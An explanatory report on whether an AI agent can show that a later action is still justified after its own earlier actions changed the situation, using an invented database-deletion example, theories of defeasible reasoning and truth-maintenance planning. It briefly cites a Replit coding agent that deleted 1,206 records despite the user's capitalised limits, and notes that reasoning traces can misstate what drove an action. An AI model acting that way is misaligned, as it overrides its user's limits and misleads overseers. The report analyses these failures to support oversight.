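# Whether an AI agent can explain why a later action is still justified after its earlier actions changed the situation

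## How an agent acts in steps, and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, seeing each result before it chooses the next action. The tools are software functions that do things like search a folder, send an email, or delete a row from a database. The agent's actions change the situation it is working in, so a reason that was good early in a task may be bad by the time the agent acts on it. Someone who stops an agent halfway through a long job and asks "why are you doing this?" usually wants to know whether the action is still justified, as well as how the agent came to plan it.

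An action's justification is the set of facts, goals, permissions and comparisons that together make it the right action to take at a given moment. The premises of a justification are the facts about the world that it depends on. AI planning researchers and philosophers of action worked on versions of this report's question long before language models could use tools. Most of the experiments on language-model agents date from 2025 and 2026.

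### The loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as language models that autonomously use tools in a loop. On each turn of the loop, the model reads its context, which is the text it can see when it chooses an action. The context includes the user's instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the history so far. The model usually writes some reasoning and then issues an action, most often a tool call. The tool runs, and its output (the observation) joins the context for the next turn. The ordered record of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory.

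*ReAct* (2022), an early description of this loop, treats a written thought as a kind of action that doesn't change the outside environment and so returns no observation. The text a model writes before it acts or answers is called its reasoning trace. It is the obvious place to look for an agent's reasons, since it is in plain language and comes right before the action. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on it alone, because reasoning traces are self-reports and can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or memory updates dominate the later decisions. The paper recommends reading each stated intention alongside the logged action, the tool's output and the change that followed.

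Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, write the loop as equations, and these show where the trouble with reasons comes from. Let $x_t$ be the latest observation in the form the model reads, $h_t$ the agent's memory (chiefly its context), $a_t$ its action and $E_t$ the state, meaning how the world outside the model stands at step $t$. Then:

- $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$: the new observation updates the memory.
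- $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$: the agent picks an action from its memory and the observation.
- $E_{t+1} = f(E_t, a_t)$: the action changes the state.

The second line does not include the state $E_t$. An agent chooses an action based on what it has observed and retained, but whether the action is right depends on the state itself. A premise can therefore become false while the text in front of the agent stays the same. The third line shows that the agent itself also causes such changes. Their effects may not be visible immediately. Aghzal and colleagues describe a wrong decision followed by a series of steps that all execute properly before anything visibly goes wrong.

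Many agents also have to stop before risky actions, describe what they are about to do and wait for the user's answer. If the user approves, the approval is added to the context as text. The user gives it in reply to a description of the state at that step, but the agent may rely on it much later, when it may no longer apply.

### Why early evidence drops out of the context

Every turn adds text, and a model can take in only a limited amount. Anthropic reports that even below this limit, models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context grows. The decline is gradual. This is partly because the transformer, the architecture behind these models, relates every token to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs, and a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones.

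Developers therefore limit what stays in the context window. In compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the window's limit and continues from the summary in a new one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details in the summary, discards redundant tool outputs, and also carries over the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later.

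A lighter method is to clear old tool results and leave the rest of the history in place. Anthropic counts this among the safest forms of compaction and asks, about a call deep in the history, "why would the agent need to see the raw result again?" *Context editing*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, also describes an option to clear earlier blocks of reasoning, so a developer can remove both the evidence for a decision and the reasons the agent wrote down when it made it. *Context Engineering for Agents*, by the blogger tangbyron, describes a set-up that replaces a cleared result with a placeholder line and lets the agent call the tool again if it needs the data.

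A good answer to Anthropic's question is that the raw result may be the evidence for something the agent has decided but not yet done. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance appears only later. Calling the tool again only partly makes up for the loss. The second call returns the current state, which the agent needs in order to act well, but to explain what has changed since the decision, the agent also needs to know what it saw the first time. A note survives pruning better than a raw result does, but its wording stays the same after the state changes. A note is stale if it was correct when the agent made it but a later change has made it incorrect.

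Even with the relevant facts in its context, a model can act on a plan that conflicts with them. Aghzal and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the possible actions on each web page it visited and told it to choose from the list. Over 300 episodes the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. Often it had settled on a strategy that did not fit the site and tried, for example, to type into a search box that did not exist. This rate comes from a single model with seven billion parameters, so it cannot be generalized to the best current models.

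On two agent benchmarks, including one on airline customer service, Chaduvula and colleagues found that inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and that runs with it had a 49% lower probability of success. A language model labelled each run from its execution record without being given the outcome, so hindsight cannot explain the association. Task difficulty might explain it, since harder tasks could cause both inconsistent tracking and failure.

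### How long the tasks have become

Longer tasks can put more steps between a reason and the action that relies on it. The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators time human experts on a set of tasks, run each model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

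In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee traces the series from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, through 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure is 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Marcus puts at 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR returned to the problem in November with a new round of evaluations, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended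 tasks and found that models were weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours, not how long an agent can work unattended. It can't be converted into a number of steps either, since METR notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. The measure is relevant here because later steps in what METR considers a long task depend on earlier ones throughout. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split into independent pieces. Its typical case is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

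The headline numbers have several limitations. Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR calls them cleaner than most paid work. Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount also doesn't always represent the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

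Figures from everyday research are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks at 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and at 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These are internal estimates on a different mix of work, so they do not contradict METR's. Both sets of figures show improvement, and both indicate that many trajectories are now long enough for an early reason to stop being valid along the way.

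### The database example

The problem can arise in four steps, as in the following invented example. A company asks an agent to clean its customer database by deleting duplicate records and permanently removing records that have been inactive for a long time.

1. The agent lists 1,200 records, each of which has a duplicate elsewhere in the database.
2. It asks the user for permission to delete the 1,200, because each has a duplicate. The user approves the deletion for that reason.
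3. The agent turns to the other part of the task and permanently removes the long-inactive records. Among them are 90 of the duplicates, that is, 90 of the copies that were supposed to remain once the listed records had gone.
4. The agent is about to delete the 1,200 listed records.

Of the listed records, 1,110 still have a duplicate at step 4. The other 90 are now the only copies, because step 3 permanently removed their duplicates. For 30 of these 90, the customer has meanwhile asked the company to erase their data, and company policy lets the agent carry out such requests. Nobody has made any request about the remaining 60.

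None of the agent's actions so far is an obvious mistake. A customer who opened a second account and stopped using the first will have one active record and one inactive one, and the agent's task included removing inactive records. For each of the 90 customers, either deletion alone would have left one record, but the two together leave none.

The agent may have trouble seeing this. The result of step 1 pairs every listed record with its duplicate, and the result of step 3 names the records that the agent removed. To learn that 90 listed records have lost their duplicates, the agent has to compare the two results. If the software around the model has cleared the older result to save space, the context may hold little more than a one-line summary, "1,200 duplicates found, user approved deletion." That line was correct when the agent wrote it. A new search at step 4 would find duplicates for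 only 1,110 of the listed records, but nothing in the summary prompts the agent to run one.

Suppose the user now asks why the agent is deleting these records, and it answers, "These are duplicates, and you approved it." Both statements were true at step 2, and together they justified the deletion. By step 4, the first is false of 90 records. The second is still true as a statement about the past, since the user did approve the deletion and has not withdrawn that approval. The agent may not be hiding anything, because these two facts may be exactly what led it to act. The justification persists for 1,110 records. For 30 others, it has been replaced by a different reason, which the agent does not mention, and for the remaining 60 it is lost. Yet the agent gives the same answer for all 1,200. What is wrong with that answer as an explanation at step 4?

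## What it means for a justification to survive a change

The agent's answer, "These are duplicates, and you approved it," explains how the agent came to plan the deletion, but it doesn't show that deleting every record is still right at step 4. Most philosophers who write about action separate these two matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). Normative reasons are facts that count in favour of an action, while motivating reasons are the reasons for which someone acts. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If the minister is corrupt and acts to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the benefit to the company is her motivating reason, but it isn't a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

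A justification consists of normative reasons, so whether it has survived a change depends on those reasons and on the situation when the agent acts.

### The parts of a justification

The traditional model of reasoning about action is the practical syllogism. A person has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get them there, so they will catch the 2.30. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, point out that someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get to London, catching the train may rule out something better, or the trip may have bad side effects. They therefore treat an argument for an action as presumptive, meaning that it stands until someone raises a question it can't answer. The idea comes from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who paired common patterns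 of argument with lists of "critical questions". Their own pattern for action has five elements:

- $R$, the circumstances in which the agent acts
- $A$, the action
- $S$, the state that the action leads to
- $G$, the goal, which is the feature of $S$ that the agent wants
- $V$, the value, which is why the agent wants it

The argument for $A$ is sound only if $R$ holds, doing $A$ in $R$ leads to $S$, $G$ is true in $S$, and $G$ promotes $V$.

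Walton's original scheme had only a "goal" where this one has $S$, $G$ and $V$. Atkinson and colleagues illustrate the split with a man in Liverpool whose friend is about to leave London for Australia. He can justify catching the 1.30 train by saying that he wants to be in London before 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires it. These answers allow different alternatives to the train, respectively driving to London, meeting his friend at Heathrow, or telephoning to apologise. A change in the situation can also affect the three answers differently. If the friend leaves early, the train will still get the man to London on time, but he will no longer have a reason to go.

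The authors list sixteen critical questions. Some test the four statements and some ask whether the elements are possible at all. Others compare the action with its alternatives and look for side effects. None asks whether anyone has permitted the action. That is understandable in a theory of how two parties argue over what is best to do, but an agent working on someone else's database needs permission as well. At step 2 of the database example, the full justification had these parts:

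| Part | At step 2 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Each customer has exactly one record, so that the company's data are accurate |
| Premise about the state | Each of the 1,200 listed records has a duplicate |
| Expected effect | After the deletion, each of these customers still has a record |
| Permission | The user approved the deletion because the records have duplicates |
| Comparison | Deleting the listed records is better than leaving both copies in place |

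### Asking the questions again after a change

*Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, by Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes a program that tests an argument for an action with a series of critical questions. The program can handle an argument that assumes the world is in a different state from its current one, as happens when an agent made its plan before the latest change. It first compares the assumed state with the current one. If they differ, it checks whether the action is still possible, whether it would still have the stated result, and whether it would still promote the value given as the reason for it. If the action is impossible, the critique ends. If the result would be different, the program gives only a warning when the action still promotes the value, but raises a fatal objection when it doesn't.

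One example is a government deciding whether to introduce speed cameras. Someone might argue that cameras would improve compliance with the law, while mistakenly believing that road deaths are already at an acceptable level. The mistake doesn't affect the justification, because cameras would improve compliance in the actual state too. After these checks, the program looks for side effects, other ways to promote the value, missed opportunities, and people who may not act as expected. Most of these produce warnings, and whoever proposed the action decides whether to go on. But if a side effect damages the value the action was supposed to promote, the justification fails.

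The assumed premise is true for the 1,110 records that still have duplicates, so the first question raises no objection to deleting them. The premise is false for the other 60. The database would still delete those records, but the justification fails because each deletion would leave a customer with no record, which doesn't make the company's data more accurate.

This outcome depends on how the agent has worded its goal. Suppose it had written "no customer has two records". Deleting a customer's only record would pass a check that the goal holds afterwards, but the goal also held before the deletion, so the agent could have achieved it by doing nothing. The question about alternatives in the 2006 scheme exposes this mistake. Wyner and colleagues attach values to the change from one state to another, so in their version an action that changes nothing relevant promotes no value.

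The program can generate questions only about what its model represents, and it covers nine of the seventeen questions in a later version of the list. If the model doesn't represent whether a customer has another record, the program will never generate a question about it. *TRACE* (2026), a schema for auditing the commitments of AI agents, also uses Walton's method. Once the auditor identifies the type of argument, the questions to ask about it are already written. An argument that passes them has provisional support but isn't proven.

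### Two ways to defeat a reason

A defeater is a new fact that supports the opposite conclusion or removes the support a reason gave. Pollock illustrates both kinds with swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone who has seen only white swans has a reason to believe that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all of them are. His report is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to believe the opposite. Next Simon, who is reliable, reports that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's report is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support Herbert's statement gave to his conclusion, without being evidence about the colour of swans. Once Herbert's report is defeated, having seen only white swans is again a reason to believe that all swans are white. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) connects this distinction to Walton's method, in which a critical question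 can attack either an argument's conclusion or the link between its premises and conclusion.

McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, describes defeat as a case where the earlier ground for a belief remains but no longer justifies it. The search result from step 1 fits this description well. It is still in the agent's log and still correct about step 1, but for 90 records it no longer supports a claim about step 4.

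Reasons for action work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact which usually favours an action can lose its force or even count against the action. For example, an action's giving pleasure normally counts in its favour, but not if the pleasure is in the suffering of others.

For the 90 records, step 3 defeats the agent's reasoning in both ways. The agent inferred that each record has a duplicate now because it had one at step 1. In Pollock's parallel case, a neighbour painted their white house blue yesterday. Having once seen the house white is no longer a reason to expect it to be white tomorrow, because the earlier observation supports a later claim only if nothing interrupted the condition in between. Removing the duplicates interrupted the condition, so it undercuts the agent's inference.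 It also gives the agent a reason not to delete these records, since each is now the company's only record of that customer.

The two kinds of defeater call for different responses. If the agent learned only that the search at step 1 had used a faulty matching rule, it would lose its evidence of duplicates but gain no reason to think there were none, so it should search again. If a new search shows that a record is the customer's only copy, the agent should keep it unless something else justifies deleting it. For 30 customers, requests for erasure remove the usual reason to keep an only copy and give the agent a separate reason to delete it.

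### Persisting, replaced or lost

After a change, the justification for an action persists if it still holds. It is replaced if it no longer holds but another justification now supports the same action. It is lost if no justification supports the action any longer.

| Listed records | Has a duplicate at step 4? | Other reason to delete | Fate of the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,110 | Yes | None needed | Persists |
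| 30 | No | The customer asked for erasure, and company policy lets the agent comply | Replaced |
| 60 | No | None | Lost |

In Pollock's account, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. By that test, the agent should delete 1,140 of the records and leave 60 alone. The test is enough for deciding what to delete but not for explaining the decision, because it treats 30 of the 1,140 like the other 1,110 even though those 30 no longer have duplicates. Deleting them is right, but the claim that their deletion is "still justified for the original reason" is false.

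This case fits one of the sixteen objections that Atkinson and colleagues list, in which the objector agrees that someone should perform the action, but for different reasons. They classify this as a dispute about what is best, not about what is true. For the 30 records it is both, because the agent's reason is also factually wrong. They note that a related objection, in which the action serves the same value through a different goal, matters when people treat a past action as a precedent for a future one. The same concern applies here, because if the user accepts "they are duplicates" as the reason for deleting these 30, that reason does not distinguish them from the 60 that the agent should keep.

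The new justification also depends on different facts. If one of the 30 customers withdrew the request before the deletion, the agent would no longer have a reason to delete that record, though a withdrawal wouldn't matter for a record that still had a duplicate. The new reason may also require more work, because an erasure request may cover the customer's data in mailing lists and order histories, while removing a duplicate only requires deleting the extra record. An agent that keeps the old reason may therefore delete the right record but leave the rest of the request undone. The permission is also different, since it comes from the company's erasure policy. Whether the user's approval at step 2 covers any of the 90 needs a separate test.

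### What can look like persistence

An agent that deletes all 1,200 records follows its plan exactly, and its explanation at step 4 matches what it told the user at step 2 word for word. Neither fact shows that the justification still holds. A plan reflects what the agent intended when it made the plan, and for 90 of the records, a true explanation at step 4 has to differ from the one at step 2. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent's statements are consistent would pass this agent, which missed the change, and fail one that noticed it.

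A good outcome is also weak evidence that an action was justified. Even if none of the 60 customers ever comes back and nobody notices that their records are gone, the agent had no good reason to delete them. An agent can also act on a sound justification and have an unlikely accident cause harm.

A true account of motive is the hardest thing to separate from persistence. An explanation is faithful if it names what in fact led the agent to act. A justification is correct if its premises and permissions hold at the moment of action, whether or not they led the agent to act. The agent's answer about why it deleted the 60 may be faithful, but it doesn't give a correct justification. An explanation can also give a correct justification without being faithful. Suppose the agent deletes the 30 as duplicates, finds the erasure requests when the user questions it, and then names the requests as its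 reason. The requests justify the deletion, but they didn't lead to it.

### Justified by the facts or by the evidence

In the cases so far, the agent could have discovered what changed. Justification is harder to judge when the agent's evidence supports one action and the facts support another. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) begins with a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. All her evidence indicates that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Objectivists hold that what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, so the doctor ought to give B. Perspectivists hold that it depends on the agent's perspective, which Kiesewetter understands as the evidence available to the agent, so she ought to give A.

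In the first case, a premise is still true, but the agent has no current evidence for it. At step 4, each of the 1,110 records still has a duplicate, but the agent last checked at step 1. Deleting the records is justified on the fact-based view, while on the evidence-based view it depends on how much support the step 1 observation still gives.

It may give a good deal. Pollock argues that everyone has to presume that most things stay as they were. A person comparing two clock towers can't look at both at once, so they assume that the first clock hasn't jumped while they turn to the second. Early AI researchers needed a similar presumption, because a planning program can't list everything that an action leaves unchanged. The presumption weakens with time. Let $\rho$ be the probability that something true at one moment is still true at the next. Pollock gives the probability that it is true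 after $\Delta t$ moments as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2\rho - 1)^{\Delta t} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.99 and each moment is one step of the agent's work, the probability is about 72% after 40 steps and falls towards 50% over longer periods. The formula assumes that a condition is as likely to return as it was to disappear. Some conditions don't return on their own, such as the presence of a duplicate that has been permanently removed. For these, the probability is $\rho^{\Delta t}$, which is about 67% after 40 steps and falls towards zero.

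The agent's intervening actions usually matter more than the number of steps. Pollock allows the presumption to fail when someone learns that a condition isn't likely to last. The agent never checked whether its removals at step 3 included the duplicates it was counting on. Until it checks, its evidence doesn't justify deleting any of the listed records in bulk, even though 1,110 of the deletions would be correct. A new search would take little effort, and the deletions its evidence justifies would then match the correct ones.

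In the opposite case, the premise has become false and the agent couldn't have known. Suppose the agent searches again just before step 4 and finds a duplicate for a certain record. A moment later an employee deletes that duplicate, and the agent deletes the listed record before any system shows the change. The evidence-based view counts this deletion as justified, but the fact-based view doesn't. The evidence-based view doesn't excuse an agent that simply failed to compare the results, as with the 90 records in the original example. If both results are still in the context, the agent's evidence already shows the loss, and Kiesewetter counts as evidence what someone would take into account if they used their rational capacities properly. If the software has cleared the older result, the agent still has reason to check before it deletes anything permanently.

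Each view leads to a conclusion that its opponents find hard to accept. In an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone comes home and flips a light switch. Through an extraordinary coincidence, this causes a flash that badly burns a neighbour. The fact-based view implies that the person ought not to have flipped the switch, which many people find implausible because nobody could have foreseen the harm.

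Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the fact-based view. Kiesewetter discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which. The only responsible choice is A. But given the facts, the best choice is whichever of B and C is the cure, so Jill knows that A is not the drug she objectively ought to give.

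Objectivists usually reply that this confuses what someone ought to do with what they deserve blame for. Jill would be to blame if she risked B or C, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves Jill with no guidance. Worse, if rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, an objectivist Jill has to intend not to give A. Philip Fox argues more generally that a normative theory must at least sometimes be able to guide action correctly, and that this is never possible if objectivism is true.

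The evidence-based view has difficulty with advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This sounds true. But if what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she had before hearing the advice, she ought to give A, and the advice seems false. Kiesewetter tries to solve the problem by attending to when an "ought" statement applies, since hearing the advice changes Jill's evidence.

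Some philosophers accept both verdicts and give them different uses. People deliberate and seek advice to find out what they ought to do given all the facts. What they ought to do given their evidence is closer to the question of whether they acted rationally or deserve blame. This distinction works well for agents. A user who asks whether a deletion is still justified is asking for something like advice, and wants to know about the records. Someone reviewing the agent's conduct afterwards also needs to know what it could see at the time. The agent can answer the user only from its evidence, so a careful answer includes when it last checked: "each of these records had a duplicate at step 1, and I have removed other records since."

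### When every step is justified

One might argue that the whole sequence of steps in a long task is justified because the first step is justified in the initial state and each later step is justified in the state that the earlier steps produced.

The second premise is false in the database example, so the example isn't a counterexample to the inference, even though the two deletions harm the 90 customers only in combination. Deleting those records as duplicates wasn't justified in the state after step 3. It seemed justified only because the agent was still relying on step 1. An agent that reassessed every step in the current state would have avoided the mistake.

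The argument can fail even for that agent. The premises establish that each step is justified, and it takes a further assumption to conclude that all of them together are. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of serious harm and the user accepts 1% for a single step. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one serious harm over 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395,$$

or about 39.5%. A user who accepts a 1% risk may well refuse one of almost 40%. Independence matters to this number. If all 50 risks came from a single fault, such as a backup that works for every step or for none, the total would stay at 1%. If no two of the harms could occur together, it would be 50%.

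The number alone doesn't refute the argument, because it also matters why 1% was acceptable. If each step has its own benefit that outweighs its 1% risk, then in expected value the 50 benefits together outweigh the 50 risks. The argument fails when the steps share a benefit that comes only once. Suppose finishing the task is worth at most a 10% risk of serious harm. If the agent weighs each step's 1% risk against the value of the finished task, it accepts every step, but it counts the same benefit 50 times. The argument also fails if the user has a limit on the total risk they will tolerate, whatever the benefit.

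Beliefs about the records add up in a similar way. Suppose the agent knows that 90 of the 1,200 have lost their duplicates but not which ones. Each record then has a 92.5% chance of still having a duplicate, so the agent might conclude of each one that it probably does, but it can't conclude that they all do. Pollock discusses the same problem for a fair lottery with a million tickets, where each ticket will almost certainly lose but one will win. He answers that nobody should conclude that a particular ticket will lose, only that it is very unlikely to win.

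Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, applies the point to human oversight. A user can approve every operation in a series without ever approving the result. Huang's main example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth day of a project. The user had set limits and written the most important ones in capital letters, so the deletion may have been unjustified as a single step, which makes it an unclear case of acceptable steps adding up to an unjustified result. The arithmetic supports the general point without this example.

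Atkinson and Bench-Capon's original scheme has a related weakness, because it considers only the state immediately after an action. In *Taking the Long View*, they extend it to include longer-term consequences. Someone who wants to keep the step-by-step argument can go further and add a limit on total risk as a premise of every step. Step $k$ is then justified only if the combined risk of steps 1 to $k$ stays below, for example, 5%. With a 1% risk per step, five steps come to 4.9% and six to 5.9%, so the sixth isn't justified. The inference now works for risk, because if every step is justified, so is the last, and its justification requires the total risk to be within the limit. To complete 50 steps under the same limit, the agent would have to keep the risk of each to about 0.1%.

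The risks of an agent's earlier steps still count towards the harm the task may cause, as long as those steps may have done harm that nobody has noticed. One objection is that if 49 steps have caused no harm, the fiftieth adds only 1%, so the agent shouldn't count the earlier risks. But an agent that drops past risks from the total after every step will never reach the limit. It also often can't tell whether a past step did any harm. If it has deleted a customer's only record, nobody may notice until that customer gets in touch.

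The limit covers only the harms that someone has thought to include. The justification also assumes that the limit still holds, and each new step can make that assumption false even if nothing else in the state has changed. To check it, the agent needs a record of the risks from its earlier steps.

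## How to record which reasons depend on which earlier steps

An agent can recheck a premise only if something has stored the premise and which action depends on it. The database agent has the results of steps 1 and 3, but nothing connects the removal of one record to the planned deletion of another. Programs have kept such connections since the 1970s. The early ones kept them for beliefs, and planning researchers applied the same idea to actions.

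### Truth maintenance

Doyle described a truth maintenance system in 1979. It runs beside a reasoning program, stores a reason for each conclusion the program reaches, and uses these reasons to trace the consequences of a change. Each reason supports a single belief, so it is narrower than the justification of an action, which also includes goals, permissions and comparisons.

In a justification-based truth maintenance system (TMS), every belief is either "in", meaning that the program currently accepts it, or "out" (de Kleer, 1986, *An Assumption-based TMS*). Each stored reason has an inlist of beliefs that must be in and an outlist of beliefs that must be out for the reason to hold. A belief is in if at least one of its reasons holds.

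Suppose record 17 is one of the 60 listed records that the agent should keep, and its duplicate was record 905. The program could store these beliefs:

| Belief | Inlist | Outlist | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 905 is gone | Step 3 removed record 905 | None | Out | In |
| Record 17 has a duplicate | Step 1 paired records 17 and 905 | Record 905 is gone | In | Out |
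| Deleting record 17 leaves the customer one record | Record 17 has a duplicate | None | In | Out |
| The agent should delete record 17 | Record 17 has a duplicate; the user approved | None | In | Out |

A teaching slide, *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, divides the relabelling into four steps. In the example they go as follows:

1. The system adds the result of step 3 as a reason for "record 905 is gone".
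2. It looks up every belief that depends on this one, directly or through others, and finds the other three in the table. It notes their current labels and gives all four a temporary mark.
3. For each marked belief, it looks for a valid reason. "Record 905 is gone" has one, so it becomes in. The only reason for "record 17 has a duplicate" requires record 905 not to be gone, so that belief becomes out. The last two beliefs need the duplicate, so they become out as well.
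4. If any belief that is now in counts as a contradiction, the system traces the assumptions behind it and gives one of them up. None does here, so the procedure ends.

Adding one fact made the program withdraw three beliefs, because the outlist already listed what would undercut the reason. If the user revoked the approval, the system could delete the reason for "the user approved" and, in the same way, relabel whatever depends on it.

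The temporary marks guard against circular support. Suppose the program had also inferred "this customer has two records" from "record 17 has a duplicate", and later stored the reverse inference. After step 3, each belief could justify keeping the other, even though nothing else supports either. De Kleer notes that Doyle's system prevents this by requiring every belief to have support that doesn't depend on that belief.

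De Kleer distinguishes not believing a claim from believing its opposite, so a belief that is out may still be true. Step 3 has undercut the claim that record 17 has a duplicate, but the program needs a further reason to conclude that it has none.

### Telling a replaced justification from a lost one

A belief can have several stored reasons. Doyle's system picks one valid reason as the current support and looks for another if that one fails. For example, record 23 is one of the 30 whose customers have asked for erasure. If the program has stored the request as a second reason, "the agent should delete record 23" is labelled "in" both before and after step 3. The current support has changed, but a program that reads only the label won't detect the change.

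De Kleer's version keeps all the alternatives in view. It gives each belief a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which the belief holds. For the deletion of a listed record, let $D$ be "the record has a duplicate", $A$ "the user approved deleting duplicates", $E$ "the customer asked for erasure" and $C$ "company policy lets the agent comply". The label is then

$$\{\{D, A\}, \{E, C\}\}.$$

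The deletion has support if every assumption in at least one of these sets currently holds. Checking this takes a simple set comparison and no relabelling.

| Listed records | Assumptions that hold at step 4 | Sets that still give support | Fate of the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,110 | $D, A, C$ | $\{D, A\}$ | Persists |
| 30 | $A, C, E$ | $\{E, C\}$ | Replaced |
| 60 | $A, C$ | None | Lost |

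To tell the first row from the second, the agent must also store which set it originally relied on. De Kleer's labels don't mark that set, and they may even drop it, because the system keeps only the smallest sets that suffice. If the agent later stored a reason that needed only the approval, the system would replace $\{D, A\}$ with $\{A\}$. The agent could still work out what to do, but it would lose the original reason it needs to explain itself.

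De Kleer designed the system to compare several solutions to a problem at once, such as several possible faults in an electronic circuit, so it tolerates contradictions. When some assumptions conflict, it records that they can't all be true and continues reasoning from each one separately. This suits the removal of record 905 and the deletion of record 17, because either is acceptable without the other. An agent that had stored this conflict before step 3 could have chosen which record to keep.

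The number of possible sets can be a problem because $n$ assumptions can form $2^n$ sets. Labels stay short when each conclusion depends on only a few assumptions, as each deletion does here.

### Causal links and threats

Planning programs keep a similar record for actions. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, define a causal link as a triple $\langle a_p, f, a_c \rangle$, in which the action $a_p$ makes a fact $f$ true and the action $a_c$ needs $f$. A threat is an action that could come between the two and make $f$ false. For record 17, the link is

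$$\langle \text{step 1},\ \text{record 17 has a duplicate},\ \text{step 4} \rangle,$$

and the removal of record 905 at step 3 is a threat to it.

The duplicate existed before the agent found it by searching in step 1. Planners can link such facts to an imaginary first step that produces the initial state. It matters to track the fact separately from the agent's information about it, because a system that tracked only where the information came from would find the search result still in the log and report no problem.

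A planner that finds a threat before acting can move the threatening step. Moving step 3 before step 1 or after step 4 keeps the link safe. If step 3 comes before step 1, the search finds duplicates for only 1,110 of the records, and the agent never lists the other 90. If step 3 comes after step 4, the outcome is no better, because the agent deletes record 17 while its duplicate, record 905, exists and then removes record 905 too. To prevent this, the removal of record 905 needs its own premise, that the customer has another record.

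Someone also has to work out which facts an action needs. The deletion tool accepts any existing record, so having a duplicate isn't one of its technical requirements. A planner can derive the need for a duplicate from the goal by regression, working backwards from what should be true after an action to what must be true before it. If the customer should have exactly one record after a deletion, they must have two before it. At step 4 the customer with record 17 has only one, so the deletion isn't justified.

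In 2007, Fritz and McIlraith used the same terms to describe when a half-finished plan remains valid. The program regresses the goal through all the remaining steps and checks whether the current state satisfies the result. If it does, the rest of the plan will still work from that state, even if it isn't the state the program expected.

Causal links can also show that a step has lost its purpose. In Borrajo and Veloso's example, a robot has a six-step plan to collect one object from each of two rooms. After the first step, another agent hands it the second object. The program deletes the link that gave the robot a reason to pick up that object, then deletes every step that no longer supplies anything to a later step or to the goal. This leaves two of the five remaining steps.

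Borrajo and Veloso compared this kind of repair with making a new plan after every unexpected change, in three simulated robot tasks. They report that repair outperformed replanning, and that only replanning reached the time limits, which it did in two cases. Deleting unnecessary steps from an old plan can't produce a better route that wasn't already in it, and repair sometimes left a longer plan. In the room task with 40 objects and a 10% chance of an opportunity at each step, the robot took 110 actions with repair and 103 with replanning.

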